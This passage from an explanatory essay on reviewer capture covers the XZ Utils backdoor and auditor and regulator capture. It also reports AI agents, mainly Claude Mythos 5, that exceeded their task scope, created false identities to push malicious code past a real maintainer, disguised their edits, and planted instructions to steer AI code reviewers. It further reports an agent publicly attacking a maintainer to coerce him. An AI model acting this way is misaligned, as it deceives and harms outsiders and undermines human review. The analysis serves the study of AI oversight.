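The evidence that they did is circumstantial but fairly strong. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. They also did not appear on the project's mailing list again. The *Timeline* concludes that they were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. A real user who created an address for one mailing list might leave just as little trace, so this argument is weaker for any single account than for the group. Jansen is the most suspicious of them because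 he contributed a change in 2023 that the backdoor later used, and he came back to promote the malicious release. His change could still have been an innocent improvement in speed.

False accounts are useful to an adversary because people give weight to agreement among strangers. Suppose a maintainer thinks there is an even chance that a change is sound, and that users are twice as likely to support a sound change as a harmful one. Three independent supporters multiply the odds by

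2 × 2 × 2 = 8,

which raises the chance that the change is sound from 50% to about 89%. If the contributor runs all three accounts, they would have supported the change whether or not it was sound, so the chance should stay at 50%. The maintainer's mistake would be about who is speaking, and rereading the code more carefully might not correct it.

The complaints' influence on Collin is less clear. The *Timeline* says the pressure worked. But Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on May 19, before the harsh emails of June, and said it was because Jia Tan had been helping. The complaints may only have hurried a promotion that months of good work had already made likely. If so, exposing the false accounts would have slowed the infiltration without preventing it. An identity check on Jia Tan would have had the same limitation, since a person with a genuine passport could have done the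 same patient work.

### Hastier approaches to other projects

On April 15, 2024, just over two weeks after Freund's public warning, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript software projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation jointly warned of what looked like another attempted takeover. According to the passage that Bachmeyer quotes, OpenJS's project council had received a series of similar emails under different names, with overlapping GitHub-associated email addresses. In them, the sender or senders urged the council to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, but didn't say what these were. They also wanted to become maintainers of the project despite having had little to do with it, but the attempt failed.

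The foundations thought this strongly resembled Jia Tan's approach. Bachmeyer was less convinced, because Jia Tan had contributed useful changes for some time before becoming a maintainer, and these people asked for control at the start. He suspected that they were ordinary criminals who had heard about the method and lacked the patience to copy it. This is a guess, since nobody has publicly identified them. The difference still matters, because a project has an obvious reason to refuse a newcomer who demands control, and Jia Tan had given Collin good reasons to agree.

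It probably also helped that the emails went to a council, whose members could compare similar messages and notice any overlap in the senders' details. Collin handled the complaints about XZ largely alone.

Bachmeyer also considers it a warning sign when someone reports a vulnerability without details that would help fix it, and says such people are probably up to no good. That seems too harsh as a general rule, because honest researchers often keep details out of public view until a fix is ready. But they should be willing to give the maintainer those details privately, so asking for them is an easy test.

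### The AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to win a maintainer's approval for malicious code without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given agents a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network, where each had to find a protected piece of data. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the runs within about an hour.

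AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 runs took actions on the live internet that went beyond the task and targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
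| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 exceeded its task in about 21% of its runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

That agent first tried permitted methods, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When these failed, it concluded that the target system got software from GitHub and looked for a project it could tamper with. It chose one belonging to a real developer with no connection to the exercise. The agent submitted a pull request containing malicious code, created several false identities, and used them to press the maintainer to approve it.

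Someone from outside the project became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. In response, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and used a false account to vouch for the change. It called the problem an honest mistake and pretended to correct it while trying to put the malicious code back. It also considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer never approved the change.

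Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and explained how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. A false account can thus outlast the agent that created it, and an account with some history is more convincing than a new one. But these agents were working on the same task within a few days of one another, so the episode is weak evidence that agents could sustain an infiltration for years.

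AISI says its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. To measure what the models could do, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents could therefore reach GitHub without breaking out of a sealed environment. AISI also had not told them to avoid the open internet or to refrain from manipulating people.

Some of the tasks were also misconfigured. Their instructions prohibited the agent from using the network it needed for the intended solution, so it appeared to have no permitted way to succeed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with this error. The error doesn't explain every case, because AISI found that the agent also went beyond its task in some runs where the instructions allowed the intended solution.

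AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If the agent believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it made a dangerous mistake but did not knowingly attack a stranger.

### Whether the agent thought the maintainer was real

In October AISI published a follow-up study of that uncertainty, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which it summarised in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The researchers replayed the incident with different information. In long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change,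 replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. Another program simulated everything that happened next, so the replays could not hurt anyone.

They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted a model as continuing the attack if it prepared, attempted or completed one.

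The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation. After about four clarifications on average, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they let it resume the task with the same information, it attacked anyway. When they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is good evidence that a lack of information was not the only reason Mythos 5 attacked, but the design has limits. The replay begins with the attack well under way, so it is better evidence of how hard the model was to stop than of why it started. The researchers note that instructions about scope would usually come from the user or system prompt, which a model might take more seriously than a line in a summary. They also rely on the models' own answers and written reasoning, which nobody can fully verify.

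Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, a later Anthropic model called Opus 5.5, never continued it. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

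Mythos 5 often justified its attack by saying that the maintainer was simulated, so the researchers listed 15 arguments of this kind that they considered invalid. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 pointed to a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was part of the exercise, though many human developers have such a file. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. All the invalid arguments they found favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task, but they lacked the training data to test that explanation.

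#### How often models seek false approval

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers built 100 other simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how far each model went. The stages they measured included creating a false identity, influencing a human reviewer and, as the final stage, trying to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs that reached the final stage |
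|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The researchers designed the exercises to test for this behaviour, switched off the cyber safeguards and started each model with a record of failed attempts, so these figures don't estimate what the models do in ordinary use. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because most of its runs used up the available memory. The model created a false identity in 27% of runs but influenced a reviewer in only 6%.

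GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was receiving were fabricated. An earlier AISI post on the same kind of test, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), says that the model created false identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts. If the model believed that no real developer would read those comments, its conduct in the simulation may not predict how it would treat a real maintainer. The attacks still went beyond what its task allowed.

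The models' stated reasons for stopping also differed. For Opus 5 and several others, the main reason was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. For Mythos 5, it was mainly practical obstacles, and in one simulated run it gave up because it could not get an email account or pass GitHub's sign-up test. This suggests that small obstacles to creating each false identity, which might deter paper mills, can sometimes stop an AI agent too, though a more capable agent might get around them.

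Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. We therefore cannot tell from these results how the newer models would treat a maintainer when they saw no sign of a test.

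#### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic agrees in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. It called the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic was judging its own model, but AISI, using different methods, also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models compared.

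Anthropic also examined the other eight runs, according to XenoSpectrum. In five of them, Mythos 5 expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions to steer the review. Anthropic considered the GitHub case about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public index of Python software. Anyone can publish a new package there without a maintainer's approval, so the model did not need to persuade a reviewer.

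### How the two attacks differ

| | XZ Utils | AISI's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 months to gain direct access, 28 to release malicious code | No more than four days |
| Identities | Jia Tan and at least three supporting names, probably under common control | Several false identities created by one agent |
| Goal | Secret access to other people's computers, for an unknown purpose | Solving a test exercise |
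| Position gained | Co-maintainer | None |
| What stopped it | An outsider noticed slow logins after the release | An outsider tested the code and the maintainer refused it |

The most important difference is who could approve the code. Jia Tan became the reviewer, whereas Mythos 5 tried to deceive one and invented other people to help persuade him. In the AISI case, a public warning that the code was malicious therefore reached an honest maintainer, who did not approve it. When Red Hat's tools found errors in XZ, Jia Tan controlled the code and covered up the cause.

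The AI agent still faked part of the review by commenting under false names. Other developers often comment on a pull request before the maintainer decides, and a maintainer may reasonably treat their comments as extra reviews. The agent posed as some of these informal reviewers, but it gained no vote of its own. If a project automatically merged changes after enough strangers approved them, the same false accounts would let the agent take over the reviewer's role.

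The agent's speed made its work easier to catch, because it had no history of useful contributions when it asked a stranger to accept its code. Jia Tan spent more than a year building such a history. Their different goals may explain part of this difference. An agent trying to finish an exercise gains nothing from a promotion next year, while someone seeking lasting access to other people's computers can wait. We can therefore infer little from the AISI incident about how patient an AI agent would be if it had a long-term goal.

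### Pressing a maintainer and replacing one

In early 2026, an autonomous AI agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer. Anthropic describes the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision and cites it as a real-world warning about autonomous agents.

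The agent pressured the maintainer who reviewed its change, but did not replace him. He still decided whether to approve the change, knew he had rejected it, and could see that the attack came from the agent that had submitted it. If he had given in, the agent would have gained approval by coercion. To replace him, it would have had to gain maintainer rights itself or get the project to give them to someone it controlled.

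The people who complained to Collin went beyond pressing him for faster approval and also asked for a new maintainer. Collin could refuse to merge a change and reconsider it later, but once he had given Jia Tan the right to merge changes, Jia Tan no longer needed his approval. A maintainer under public attack can ask a colleague to take over the decision, but XZ's other maintainer was Jia Tan.

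## Reviewers who depend on those they review, from auditors to AI evaluators

Jia Tan needed more than a year of useful work, and probably several false accounts, to gain control over what went into XZ Utils. A company that wants a lenient audit can start more easily, without false identities or a secret deal, because it legally chooses and pays the accounting firm that examines its books.

To show capture, an investigator needs evidence both that the reviewer depends on the party under review and that the reviewer persistently favours it. An auditor may depend heavily on a client and still refuse to approve its accounts, and a lenient auditor may be lazy rather than captured. Dependence makes biased verdicts more likely, but it does not show that any particular verdict was biased.

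### How dependence can tilt a verdict

Money is the most familiar reason reviewers depend on those they review. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron, the energy company that collapsed the following year, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Suppose an auditor expects eight more years of fees at $1 million a year, and a critical report would raise the chance of dismissal by 25 percentage points. Publishing the report would then cost the auditor an average of $2 million in fees. The client doesn't have to offer a bribe, as the client does in Tirole's model, or even mention the fees. In an experiment in India, auditors reported factories' pollution more accurately once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

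The hope of a future job can similarly lead an inspector to go easy on a likely employer, but it can also make the inspector stricter, to build a reputation for being hard to fool. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through 284 accounting cases. On the whole, lawyers who later moved to private firms had enforced the law more aggressively, though some subgroups showed signs of currying favour.

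Reviewers also depend on those they review for information. A company can be slow to answer an unwelcome reviewer, or choose which engineers explain the system. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this problem is severe for AI. Apollo, which tests whether AI models work against their developers, points out that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. That is probably right, but evaluators with more access also have more to lose if the company withdraws it.

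A shared outlook is the hardest of these influences to prove. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing about how banks were regulated before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, look up to or know socially. He called this cultural capture. It doesn't require self-interest, and regulators may also agree with bankers because the bankers are right, so agreement alone doesn't prove capture.

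### Stigler's theory and a test for capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that adds a dollar to every fare costs each passenger too little to be worth fighting, but it can earn a few companies enough to pay for lobbyists and campaigns. Stigler expected companies to seek subsidies, limits on new competitors and other benefits from government.

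One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set stricter limits where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks competed most directly with trains, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks. Stigler also allowed for road quality, since heavy trucks damage weak roads.

This pattern suggests that state laws followed the interests of organised groups, but it does not show which weight limit would have served the public best, or what any railway did to get the limit it wanted. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), object that people often allege capture without proving it. A rule that helps an industry may also help the public. Meat inspection, for example, protects consumers and helps large packers sell their meat.

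Carpenter and Moss reserve the word for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, an investigator has to:

- say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could contradict
- show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended the move and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

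They also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. Under weak capture, the industry reduces the regulation's benefit, but the public is still better off with it than without it.

The test is stricter than the definition of capture used here because it requires intent. A reviewer who grows lenient out of friendship, without anyone planning it, is captured but does not meet the test.

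### KPMG and the inspectors' lists

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a sample of the audits that accounting firms have completed. Firms are not supposed to know far in advance which audits it will choose.

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, did badly in these inspections. US prosecutors said it received about twice as many adverse comments in 2014 as its competitors. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB official who brought confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect. In later years an official still at the board who wanted a job at KPMG leaked more lists of planned inspections. According to the SEC's 2019 order against KPMG, senior staff then had people review and revise the paperwork for audits the firm had already signed off, so that inspectors would find fewer faults. The scheme came to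 light in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it internally. KPMG admitted the facts in the order and paid a $50 million penalty.

Advance notice can make an inspection useless. Suppose a firm has completed 1,000 audits and 300 are faulty. Inspectors who choose 50 at random should find about 15 faulty ones. If the firm learns in advance which 50 and repairs the paperwork, the inspectors may find none and conclude that the rest are fine, although about 285 faulty audits remain.

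The KPMG case easily meets most of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Investors needed the inspections to reflect the quality of the firm's ordinary audits, the leaks made its work look better than it was, and KPMG's admissions establish intent and action. But the board as a whole was not captured. Its other inspectors were apparently working honestly from paperwork that KPMG had altered. The firm learned which audits would be inspected, partly through the prospect of a job at KPMG, and used that knowledge to deceive the rest of the board.

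### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has long relied on manufacturers' employees for some of the checking. Under the system that applied to the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing selected the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA, and they reported to Boeing's managers.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false readings from a single sensor.

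The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes several occasions when Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to protect the agency's interests. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS failure, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some may have resisted the pressure, so these figures indicate how serious the risk was but not how many verdicts changed.

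The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request in disputes over lightning protection on the 787 and how well the 737 MAX's rudder cables would survive an engine breaking apart. These decisions are the best evidence of capture in the case because the safety rules provide a measure of the public interest, the managers moved towards Boeing's position, and Boeing had asked them to. But a manager can overrule a specialist for sound engineering reasons, and the committee relied heavily on the specialists who had lost the argument.

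MCAS itself is a less clear example. In 2021 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in it left the FAA with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The same year, in a settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. The pilots would have had little reason to mislead that group if they had expected it to approve whatever Boeing wanted. So Boeing had its own employees review part of the work, and also deceived reviewers over whom it had less control.

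The evidence points to what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because it doesn't show that the public would have been safer without certification.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

AI companies have mostly let outside assessors in voluntarily. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work on this basis.

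*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

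These terms are better for METR than earlier ones. Anthropic had the right to block publication of a review that was agreed before the announcement and published on October 20. It did not use that right or redact anything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

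Anthropic chose its own evaluators, which include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than the others. It says evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess. Donations fund METR, although AI companies supply it with access and tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for model use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment so far, but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. METR therefore depends on Anthropic much more for access than for income.

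That assessment estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For this assessment, which began in August, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. Anthropic said it was removing confidential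 information that could help other AI developers move faster.

A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to give the committee the unredacted report and accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Keeping details of its methods from competitors is a plausible reason for Anthropic's redactions, but the committee can't check this without seeing what Anthropic removed.

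#### The investigation of Anthropic's security incidents

METR has also agreed to investigate four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Anthropic says METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

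Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Before the investigation began, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR under the agreement discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. An outside review can thus be useful even if the company chose the reviewer, because preparing for it makes the company look again at its own records.

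The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and extending it requires both sides' consent, so Anthropic could decline to continue. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, which is reassuring but weaker than giving METR a right to finish.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses their internal workings). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for publication, cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed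 and for publication to be delayed.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing power, equipment and a place to work. OpenAI must approve each participating Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant further access, although Transluce will report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

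The agreements differ most in what the public will be able to learn:

| | Length | What may stay out of the public report | What the assessor may say about this |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Ongoing | Information in narrow, preset categories | Whether the redactions are justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information, and some of what employees say | How the omissions affect its conclusions |
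| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The restriction on internal-only models matters because Transluce will test at least one, which may be more advanced than any model available to the public. However, the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, so OpenAI's managers do not make the final decision inside the organisation.

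Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

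NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that employees need OpenAI's approval to speak freely to Apollo. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots. She objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

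METR's first phase covers OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the limits of that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The prospect of a sale that large would make Goodfire much more dependent on OpenAI than any assessment fee would, but turning it down is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

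### Whether AI evaluators are captured

The public needs an accurate account of the risks AI companies are taking. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would have to show that an assessor's account moved towards what the company wanted, and that the company intended this and helped to cause it.

METR's published verdicts so far suggest that it is independent of Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of its models automating research. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer who wanted above all to please Anthropic would probably have left that out. But a captured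 reviewer may criticise a company on some points while going easy on others, so these two unwelcome findings are only modest evidence of independence.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the case against METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. He also considers METR too small for the job, and says any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest.

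Gyges makes a good case that METR depends on Anthropic and may share its outlook. That is weaker than showing that METR changed a verdict to suit the company. His objection to the comparison with bank supervisors is stronger, because they have legal powers that METR lacks. METR can publish a critical report, but it cannot order Anthropic to stop using a model.

The redactions also make capture harder to detect. An outsider who suspects that METR was too lenient can't compare its conclusions with most of the evidence that mattered, because Anthropic has withheld it. METR faced a similar limit in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because the companies had to approve the release of non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, but readers can't check this.

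Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Financial auditors apply settled rules, but researchers have no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Assessors therefore have to rely heavily on judgement, and two honest assessors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. This leaves more room for a shared outlook to influence them. It also lets the company influence the result without pressuring anyone, by inviting back whichever assessor it finds more reasonable.

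### Influence on public overseers

Governments may also depend on the companies they oversee. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. The experts mentioned agenda-setting (15), advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10) and information management (9). They mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules or rules with the wrong priorities. The study is a good guide to where capture might occur, but it records what experts believe and doesn't show that a company changed a particular decision.

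People also move between AI companies and government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. The same year, Rishi Sunak, who as British prime minister had set up what is now the AI Security Institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. The British committee that vets former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for the companies, and he said he would give his pay to charity. Staff have also moved from companies to government, which is unsurprising because few people outside the industry know the technology well. As with the SEC's lawyers, job changes alone don't show whether officials went easy on future employers, and in the KPMG case investigators also had leaked lists as evidence.

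Companies and their backers also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose supporters include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour lighter regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. This spending is clear evidence of intent and action because its purpose is to influence policy, but it does not always succeed. After the November elections, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring safety rules had done well.

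#### The dispute over US legislation

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

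Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence. A licence could require evaluators to meet standards of competence and independence, and the government could withdraw it from one that approved bad work. Without licences, a company might choose the least demanding evaluator. But Stigler saw occupational licensing as a way for people already in a trade to keep others out, and the evaluators with the best access to AI companies might write the standards. Licensing would also be difficult while researchers disagree about how to measure the risks. A company that picks its own evaluator could exploit either arrangement, since even a licensed evaluator wants to be hired again.

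In late November Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a broader plan for companies developing the most advanced AI, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

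Sacks had similarly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought harmed start-ups. Stigler's theory gives this argument some support, because large companies can afford lawyers, assessments and delays more easily than new competitors can. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and established companies that agree to slow down together might also be protecting themselves from competition.

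Amodei argues that AI is advancing too fast for people to keep control of it, and that limiting how quickly AI can improve itself would keep humans involved. His plan would also restrict Anthropic, which would have to accept evaluators and delay using its own best models. Rules that happen to suit Anthropic could still serve the public if the danger is real, but they could burden newcomers for little benefit if it is exaggerated.

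Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules too weak to restrain it and of seeking rules strict enough to shut out its competitors. A single law could do both, for example by requiring assessments that are expensive but easy to pass. Congress has not passed either proposal, so there is no policy change to measure. Anthropic has tried to influence the law, but whether its lobbying would serve the public depends on how dangerous the models are and on what the final law requires, including who chooses the evaluators.

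## AI models as reviewers of other AI models' work

A handful of METR staff cannot read everything that Anthropic's models write, and neither can Anthropic's own employees. AI companies therefore use AI models for much of the checking.

During training, a grading model may compare two answers and pick the better one, and the company then trains its product to give more answers like the one picked. Models also score answers in tests, check code and read transcripts of what other models did. Outside AI companies, some peer reviewers give a paper to a chatbot and submit the review it writes.

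Suppose three AI reviewers all approve a faulty program. They may all have missed the fault because of a shared blind spot, without anyone intending it. Someone who controls their instructions or training may have steered them towards approval, which is a way of taking over the reviewer's role. Or they may have recognised the fault and approved the program anyway to protect the model that wrote it, which would resemble a review ring that no human had organised.

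### Reviewers with the same blind spot

In the earlier example, three reviewers each catch 60% of bad items, and any one of them can block an item. A bad item passes 6.4% of the time if the reviewers err independently, but 40% of the time if they always miss the same faults, as copies of one model would.

Most groups of AI reviewers fall somewhere in between. Researchers describe how far with the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to another's and 1 when they always err together. A simple model treats the three reviewers as copies on a share ρ of items and as independent on the rest. A bad item then passes with probability

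0.4ρ + 0.064(1 − ρ).

A second formula gives the effective number of reviewers, meaning how many independent ones would give an equally precise average. For n reviewers it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

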